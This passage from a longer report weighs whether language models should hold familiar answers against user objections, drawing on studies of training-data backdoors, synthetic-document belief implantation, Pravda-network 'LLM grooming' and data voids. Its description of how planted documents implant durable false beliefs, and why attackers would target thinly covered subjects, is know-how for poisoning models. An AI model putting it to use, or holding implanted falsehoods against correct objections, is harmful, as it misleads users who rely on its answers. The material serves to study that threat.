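Souly and colleagues planted backdoors, which make a model behave unusually when a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Their result is narrower than DFRLab's reading of it, which is that 250 documents can compromise a model's answers. Ordinary text gives a model no evidence about what should follow an arbitrary trigger, so little of the training data conflicts with the planted documents, whereas a false claim about a well-known fact conflicts with every document that states the truth.

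Suppose a model's confidence in an answer equals the share of documents that support it, and an attacker plants 250 documents supporting a false answer. The model's confidence in the false answer would be about 0.25% if 100,000 documents give the true answer, but about 93% if only 20 do. Real models don't follow document counts this closely, but a fixed number of planted documents should do far more damage where few documents give the true answer.

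### False beliefs that survive an argument

The experiment that comes closest to testing whether repetition makes a model hold firmly to an error is also in *Believe It or Not*. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers had a language model write about 40,000 documents that treated the claim as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B further on the mixture. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

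The researchers then challenged the model by telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The model mostly kept its implanted beliefs, and often tried to persuade Claude by citing details from the planted documents. When the researchers put the same claims in the prompt instead, the model often abandoned them under pressure.

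More reasoning didn't help either. Qwen3 32B, trained the same way, kept its implanted beliefs about as often after long reasoning as after short. In one case it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice and still recommended 450°F. Models reversed their position partway through their reasoning in no more than about 10% of cases. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already believe.

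Several of the findings bear directly on familiarity:

- **Number of documents.** Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Further documents mainly helped with the least plausible claims.
- **Copies.** For plausible claims, showing the model a smaller set of documents many times worked about as well as showing it 40,000 different ones once.
- **Prior probability.** The more probable the original model found a false claim, the easier it was to implant. This accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures.
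- **Credibility.** It made no clear difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none.

At least in this setting, an unreliable source in the training data seems to influence a model about as much as a reliable one. When sources appear in a prompt, however, Schuster and colleagues found that models usually prefer information from a government agency to information from an anonymous account.

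Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, were much more fragile than plausible ones. The model would use the false law to solve physics problems but identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

The model gave up its implanted false belief far more often when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth than when an opponent merely argued against it. But false search results had swayed the original model about as strongly, so the model may have been following the search tool regardless of which account was better. A familiarity rule that ignored search results would block the false ones, but it would also remove one of the few things that corrected an implanted error.

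Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, also compared beliefs from training with beliefs from a prompt. They trained one version of Qwen3 8B to treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They trained 25 other versions, each on 10,000 documents about a single false claim. A simulated user then asked whether the model was sure and said that authoritative sources contradicted it. The versions trained on documents kept their false claims more often than the version that read them in its prompt.

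According to these results, a model can hold on to what it learned in training better than what it has only read in a conversation when a speaker challenges it. This supports the rule when the training text is right, but when the text is wrong, the model also resists users who correctly object.

A model may defend an implanted belief in debate without using it elsewhere, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that in early experiments, models reliably stated an implanted belief when asked directly but often failed to use it in practical tasks. Slocum's team found that models did use implanted beliefs in most of its tests, and the later researchers changed the training recipe so that models would draw on the belief more readily.

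These experiments are also very different from planting text on the web, because the researchers gave each model its planted documents in a concentrated dose at the end of training, and every document fitted the same detailed story. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) tested a weaker dose by training Qwen3 32B on documents that described most users of AI chatbots as exploitative. The model's beliefs about users shifted even when these documents made up only 1% of the training tokens. In the paper's main experiments, the shift persisted when a message told the model that its training had included false information.

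Even 1% of the largest pretraining dataset that Souly and colleagues used would be about 5 million documents of the length used in *Believe It or Not*. But if the number of documents matters more than their share, as it did for backdoors, a few thousand might be enough to plant a belief. These experiments can't confirm that, because the one that planted documents in pretraining tested backdoors, not false factual claims.

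### Do publishing networks succeed?

Some organisations already publish at this scale. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, only republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, has warned that the network seems designed to influence chatbots more than human readers, a practice known as LLM grooming.

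In March 2025, the company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises that report for not publishing all its prompts, using obscure questions, and counting some answers that had flagged the claims as disinformation. The researchers ran their own test in April 2025, with 13 prompts and four chatbots. Of 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed.

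They attribute these cases to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow prompts, 20 from prompts about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, and none from the three prompts about broad claims that major news outlets had debunked.

This is good evidence that chatbots rarely use Pravda when better sources exist. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a network trying to influence chatbots would have good reason to publish where better sources are missing. Lawfare describes both data voids and deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots, and Ridl argues that the two sets of findings don't contradict each other.

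Later audits also got very different results depending on their questions. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) found that 18% of 300 answers about the war in Ukraine cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda sites. The share was 11% for neutral questions and 24% for questions that demanded support for a pro-Russian view. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers. The figure would be lower if it excluded contested claims, but the choice of subjects probably explains much of the gap between 5% and 70%.

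Language can make a similar difference. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants around the 2026 Latvian election. Answers in Russian cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rate didn't rise before the election, and the researchers attribute the citations mainly to how the assistants choose sources.

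Most of this evidence concerns pages that a chatbot retrieves while answering, not what it learned in training. A rule based on training familiarity might even help against such pages, if the model had already learned enough to reject them. Developers can also block a bad website from search results, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder.

DFRLab instead looked for evidence of training in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. By November 2025, the archive held about 40,000 pages from Pravda's English-language site, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still tiny compared with the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

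To see whether such material reaches a model, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The archive had saved that article at least 17 times. But the model couldn't reproduce articles from another Russian operation, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The researchers couldn't test most of Pravda's output because Llama's training data ended too early.

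Reproducing an article shows that a model has memorised it, but not that the model would assert its claims when asked. A model could complete the text of a famous hoax and still reject the hoax in conversation. The RT result shows that propaganda can get through a large developer's filters, while the failure with the other operation shows that an article's presence in the archive isn't enough for a model to reproduce it. It is still unknown whether a propaganda network has changed what any major model believes.

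### Which claims are protected and which are exposed

Steadfastness based on familiarity would best protect claims that many independent sources support, such as the basic laws of physics or the outcome of a world war. No single user can change that support, and an attacker would have to publish an enormous amount of text to outweigh the honest sources. Implanted claims about gravity were fragile, which suggests that even thousands of concentrated documents may not be enough. Independence matters because an attacker could also make a claim look common by getting it copied across many sites.

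Models are much more vulnerable to false claims about recent events, because their training data may contain nothing that contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to detect implanted falsehoods in a smaller Llama model. The probes caught most of them, but missed every claim about events after the model's original training data ended. Developers may therefore have the most trouble detecting false beliefs about recent events, which are also the easiest to implant.

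Models are vulnerable to manipulation on local matters for similar reasons. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, asked four chatbots in three languages whether internationally renowned artists had criticised Armenia's prime minister. Fake videos of rock stars doing so had circulated months earlier, and the chatbots answered yes in 11 of 24 cases. This only suggests that the videos influenced the answers, because "yes" would be correct if even one such artist had really criticised the prime minister, and one of the answers named a singer who wasn't in the fake videos the article describes.

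In some languages, a few publishers can supply much of the available text on any subject. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media accounts for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. State media often reports accurately, but where it is this common, there may be few independent reports to contradict a false official account.

A fact that few sources record is vulnerable both before and after an attack. Suppose three web pages correctly give the year a small town's library opened. The model's confidence in that year may be below the threshold, so any user could talk it into another. If someone then publishes hundreds of pages with a false year, and a developer trains the model on them, its confidence in the false year may rise above the threshold. The model would then stick to the false year even if a librarian who knew the right one corrected it.

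A manipulator facing such a rule would therefore have reason to publish false claims instead of arguing for them, and to choose subjects that few others write about. This takes more effort than deceiving a chatbot in one conversation and is less certain to work, but a successfully planted claim would reach everyone who asked the model about that subject.

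## Which errors would steadfastness based on familiarity entrench?

False claims can become common without anyone planting them, because people repeat mistakes in good faith and old reports stay online after they are out of date. A model that keeps every answer that appeared often enough in its training data will keep these errors too, even when a user correctly objects, and how often that happens depends on who objects.

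### How often a disputed answer is true

Suppose 90% of a model's familiar answers are true, so that out of 1,000 such answers, 900 are true and 100 are false. Users mostly object to the false ones, but a few dispute a true answer by mistake, and manipulators do so on purpose:

| Users | True answers disputed | False answers disputed | Share of disputed answers that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly honest | 2% (18 answers) | 40% (40 answers) | 31% |
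| With many manipulators | 10% (90 answers) | 40% (40 answers) | 69% |

A model that always kept its familiar answers would be wrong in 69% of disputes if most users were honest, even though those answers are right 90% of the time overall. It would be right in 69% of disputes if many users were manipulators. Its answers and its confidence in them are the same in both cases.

If a model's confidence is well calibrated, and users dispute a share *a* of its true answers and a share *b* of its false ones, a disputed answer is more likely to be true than false only when the model's confidence before the dispute was above b / (a + b). This threshold is 95% with mostly honest users and 80% with many manipulators, so a model with 90% confidence should give up its answer in the first case and keep it in the second. A developer who sets a single threshold is assuming a particular mix of users. That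 mix probably differs between subjects, since manipulators care more about elections and vaccines than about chess openings.

A model can give up its answer without adopting the user's. Suppose the mostly honest users supply the right answer in 30 of the 40 cases where the model is wrong. If the model always adopted their answer, it would be right in 30 of 58 disputes, or 52%. That is better than the 31% it would get by always keeping its own answer, but still unreliable, so the model would often do best to say that it is unsure or to look for more evidence.

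### Shared myths

Steadfastness based on familiarity could most obviously entrench popular myths, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. A high threshold would entrench only myths that people often repeat and seldom debunk. One candidate is the claim about magnets and arthritis, since Jia and colleagues found more documents supporting it than opposing it.

When a model repeats a myth, such as that broken mirrors bring bad luck, users who believe it have no reason to object, so most objections will come from people who know it is false. A defender of steadfastness could argue that yielding is worse because users believe the same myths as the model, but this overlap makes corrections rarer without making them less reliable.

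The reply is stronger when users believe a myth that the model has learned to reject, as with many of the psychology myths that Koopman and Zuccon tested. Suppose a model rejects a certain myth 80% of the time, 60% of users believe the myth, and half of the users who disagree with the model say so. Users then dispute 30% of the model's true answers and 20% of its false ones, so an objection slightly raises the probability that the model was right, from 80% to 86%.

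A rule based on familiarity may not distinguish between these two situations, because in both the model gives an answer that is common in its training text and a user rejects it. To tell them apart, the model would have to consider what the user says, such as whether the objection includes a reason or source that the model can check.

### Facts that have changed

Training text also goes out of date. Until October 2026, many computer scientists believed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices. Under ETH, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm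 for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

OpenAI disproved this with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

2^(O(n × log log n / √log n))

according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog he shares with fellow computer scientist Bill Gasarch. The fraction that multiplies n in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c. Ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is about 0.13 when n is 2^10,000 and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. An internal Claude model had found an algorithm of its own on 16 October without human input, as reported in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both results have computer-checked proofs.

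Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes a post Gasarch had drafted about two years earlier, in which he called ETH "widely believed". His reasons for believing it were that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm and that, in his opinion, none existed. He regretted having no stronger argument, like the one that makes him doubt such problems can be solved in polynomial time, which is that every problem in NP could then be solved in polynomial time too. The draft also endorsed two other popular conjectures about the limits of algorithms, and AI refuted both in the same month as ETH. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true, so Gasarch counts himself right about one in four.

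A model whose training ended before October 2026 could have been trained on 27 years of papers that treat ETH as a reasonable assumption, and none that refute it. If a user now says that ETH is false, a model that follows the familiarity rule will keep answering that nobody has refuted it. ETH was false all along and only people's knowledge changed, but the result for the model is the same as if the fact itself had changed.

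Retraining would help only slowly if confidence followed document counts. Suppose 10,000 documents treat ETH as an open question, and 1,000 new ones a year report that it is false. The old view would remain more common for ten years. A capable model might learn that newer reports replace older ones, but it would then be relying on dates as well as frequency.

The model shouldn't concede too much, either. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm does no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow adds in Computational Complexity that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, and that the statements researchers derived from ETH may still be true. A model that accepted the refutation should therefore still disagree with a user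 who says 3-SAT is now easy in practice. A rule that keeps or drops whole answers would handle this badly, because an answer such as "3-SAT takes exponential time" combines a false claim about the theoretical limit with a practical point that still holds.

Chatbots have already denied true reports of recent events. Hours after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it, and ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. The training data for that version ended in September 2024, according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity, an AI search engine, suggested that any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Marcus reports in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT also mentioned sensational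 headlines as a source of confusion, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not deny the capture.

These replies would have been good if the capture had been a hoax. The training text predated the event, so it could not show whether the capture was real. When CJR's researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the earlier error came from inconsistent decisions about when to search, since the developer was unlikely to have retrained the model so quickly.

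We don't know whether confidence in the old facts made ChatGPT less likely to search. If a developer made searching depend on familiarity, the model would search least when an old fact was very well known, which is also when it would give a sudden change the lowest probability. Searching whenever a user says that something has changed would be safer. That would be easy to justify for heads of state and sporting records, which change often, but harder for ETH, which had looked stable for decades.

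### Knowledge that few people have

Specialists often know a condition or an exception that popular accounts omit. One example concerns edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another. In 2015, Backurs and Indyk showed that no algorithm can compute it much faster than the standard methods if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

Some press reports left out the condition. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow discusses computer scientist Moshe Vardi's complaint that the press was overselling results like this one by claiming that existing methods could not be improved. Fortnow agreed that researchers could not be completely confident in the stronger version of ETH, though he thought they were unlikely to disprove it soon. The simple claim might easily appear more often in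 a model's training data than the qualified one. If the model followed the familiarity rule, it would reject a correction from a specialist who pointed out the missing condition.

That condition is now known to be false, because the stronger hypothesis implies ETH, and ETH is false. There may still be no faster way to compute edit distance, but the 2015 argument no longer shows this, even in the careful version that specialists give. A model could therefore be two steps behind a user who works in the field.

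Chen, Huang and colleagues found that models asked about local customs commonly substitute an answer that is better known worldwide, but they didn't test what happens when a local person objects. If the substitute has a high probability because outsiders write about it so much, a model following the familiarity rule would keep it, even though someone from the community is a better authority on its customs than most of the text.

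The risk of entrenching an error is greatest on subjects where outsiders write a lot and specialists know something different. Some specialist knowledge is not at risk. For example, hardly anyone has written about Adam Kalai's birthday, so no single wrong date is familiar, and a model following the rule would yield to someone who knew the right one.

Dispute rates alone won't show which objections come from specialists. Suppose 1% of users are specialists, who dispute 80% of a model's false answers and none of its true ones. Everyone else disputes 1% of answers at random. Users then dispute about 1.8% of false answers and 1.0% of true ones. If 90% of the answers are true, a disputed answer is still true 83% of the time. A model that treats all objections alike should therefore keep its answer, but it will be wrong every time a specialist objects. It can avoid this only by considering the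 content of the objections.

### Can an answer vouch for itself?

Philosophers have debated whether people may use their confidence in a claim to dismiss someone who disagrees with it. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, David Christensen argues that people deciding how much weight to give someone else's opinion about a claim should not rely on the reasoning behind their own initial belief in it. He calls this principle Independence. Otherwise, they could argue that the claim is true, so anyone who denies it must be wrong. A non-expert could use that argument to dismiss a whole field of experts.

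The familiarity rule conflicts with this principle because it lets a model dismiss an objection because it is confident in the disputed answer. A more independent test would be how often answers of that kind turn out to be right when similar users dispute them. The 31% and 69% in the first example are such rates, and a developer could estimate the real rates by checking a sample of past disputes.

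To illustrate the problem of self-assessment, Christensen imagines a drug that makes people worse at algebra without their noticing. Someone with an even chance of having taken it should be much less sure of their algebra, however clear it seems. Confidence based on frequency has a similar weakness, since it can be as high for a common mistake as for a common truth.

He also points out that people can't use their own conclusion to check itself. If two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill and one gets $43, having reached that answer gives them no extra reason to believe it, but the other friend also getting $43 would. The same applies when a model becomes more confident because its first answer is still in the conversation, an effect Tran found when measuring sequence likelihood.

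Whether repeating the reasoning helps depends partly on how we read the principle. Brauer notes in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning* that "the reasoning behind your initial belief" could mean one particular run through an argument or the argument in general. Under the first reading, a model could redo a sum and count the second result as a new check, which makes sense because the first attempt might have contained a slip. This makes much less sense for a fact recalled from training, because the second attempt draws on the same text and will probably repeat any error in it.

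Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that views like Christensen's give too little weight to the original evidence. Suppose two equally capable people look at the same evidence, and one becomes 20% confident in a claim while the other becomes 80% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%. But if the evidence in fact supports 20%, the first person read it correctly and the second didn't, and Kelly finds it implausible that both should move equally far. According to his total evidence view, they should consider both the original evidence and the fact that they disagree, so in this case both should end up somewhere between 20% and 50%.

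Christensen replies that compromise is the right response to the disagreement, which is only one piece of evidence. The person who started at 80% still has a separate reason to move further, because the original evidence never supported that much confidence. On this reading, Independence limits how people may dismiss an objection but doesn't require them to ignore what they knew. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to the principle and proposes a revised version.

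Kelly's view gives weight to the evidence that originally supported an answer. A model's confidence is a response to its training text, not the evidence itself, so Kelly's view does not justify a model in holding firm just because it is confident. Kelly makes a similar distinction about people, arguing that if facts about what people believe outweighed all other evidence, someone who knew of no opinion but their own would be justified in believing whatever they already believed. The familiarity rule likewise treats a model's confidence in an answer as enough to justify keeping it.

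Kelly's argument would help a model only if the model produced evidence that bears on the dispute. One of his examples is a friend who says that each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450. Anyone who knows that the whole bill came to less can dismiss this, however good the friend usually is at arithmetic. A model could do the same if it recalled a fact that ruled out the user's claim, or worked out the answer step by step, but not just because it gave its own answer a high probability.

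Most of this debate concerns people who have the same evidence, but a user who has read the refutation of ETH has evidence that an older model lacks. Kelly says that people with different evidence should combine it and believe what the total supports. So under either view, the older model should look at the proof, and it would have no good reason to insist that ETH still stands.

### When do more believers add evidence?

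A model might still have a reason to trust common claims, because many people's agreement can outweigh one person's objection. Kelly describes a mathematician who finds a valid proof and shows it to colleagues one at a time, and each says it is unsound. The mathematician should become less certain, despite being right. If enough capable people independently reach the same verdict, their agreement can eventually outweigh almost any other evidence.

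That conclusion depends on the colleagues judging the proof separately. As Kelly puts it, "Numbers mean little in the absence of independence." He cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that almost all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Many had probably followed their teachers, so their number added little to the teachers' own opinions. A model trained mainly on Oxford essays could become very confident in the distinction with no more evidence for it than a model trained on Harvard essays had against it.

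Alvin Goldman has argued that people who follow an expert add evidence if they would have rejected some of the expert's mistakes, but not if they would have believed the expert no matter what. Jennifer Lackey has argued that it is hard to specify which kind of dependence makes agreement worthless as evidence. The number of documents that repeat a claim doesn't show whether the journalists who wrote them tested it or pasted it from a press release.

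*Belief dependence* (2019) proposes that the weight of an agreement depends on whether people should have expected it in advance. If a group of experts was certain to agree, their shared opinion counts for no more than one expert's. Suppose three experts say yes, two say no, and each is right 70% of the time. If all five judged separately, yes has a probability of 70%. If the three were certain to agree with each other, they count as one expert against two, and no has a probability of 70%.

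This test suits ETH well. Anyone who had read a few papers in the field could have predicted that the next one would also treat the hypothesis as plausible, so that paper added little new evidence. Serious attempts to find a faster algorithm provided more, because any of them might have succeeded. But most papers that mentioned ETH used it to derive other results rather than reporting such attempts, and each of them would still have made the hypothesis more familiar to a model.

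In a sense, training gives less weight to predictable text, because once a model assigns a sentence a probability close to 1, the penalty is close to zero and another copy barely changes the model. But by then, earlier copies have made the sentence probable. To follow the principle in *Belief dependence*, training would have to discount any copy that was predictable from other documents, and do so before the copy raised the model's confidence.

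One good proof can outweigh all this repetition. Researchers can judge whether a computer-checked refutation of ETH is valid without counting how many people believed ETH. A proof-checking program could also have settled the lone mathematician's case. A model that can check such a proof should give it far more weight than the number of papers that assumed the opposite.

### Model output in later training text

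Developers now train models partly on text written by earlier models, which could make common errors more common. Suppose 60% of human documents on some question repeat a mistake. If a model also made the mistake 60% of the time, adding its output to the training text would leave that share unchanged. But a chatbot that always gives its most probable answer would make the mistake every time. If half of the next training set came from that chatbot and half from people, the mistake's share would rise to 80%.

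With a confidence threshold of 75%, a model trained on the first set would give up the mistake when a user objected, while one trained on the second would keep it. The share would stay at 80% if people kept writing as before and the mix stayed the same, but it would rise further if people began to learn the mistake from chatbots. Steadfastness could add to the problem, because a model that rejects a correction will produce more text defending the mistake and less retracting it.

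The closest evidence that this can happen comes from *Believe It or Not*, where a language model wrote the documents that implanted false beliefs. But those documents all promoted a few chosen claims. Ordinary chatbot output is more varied and makes up an unknown share of later models' training data, so its effect could be much weaker.

Model-written text can also correct an error. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT, which is labeled as mostly AI-generated, contradicts the assumption in most earlier papers. Unlike another restatement of a popular claim, it adds evidence, because anyone can run the proof through a checker. Such labels could help developers leave out model-written repetition while keeping new results, if the labels stay attached when other websites copy the text.
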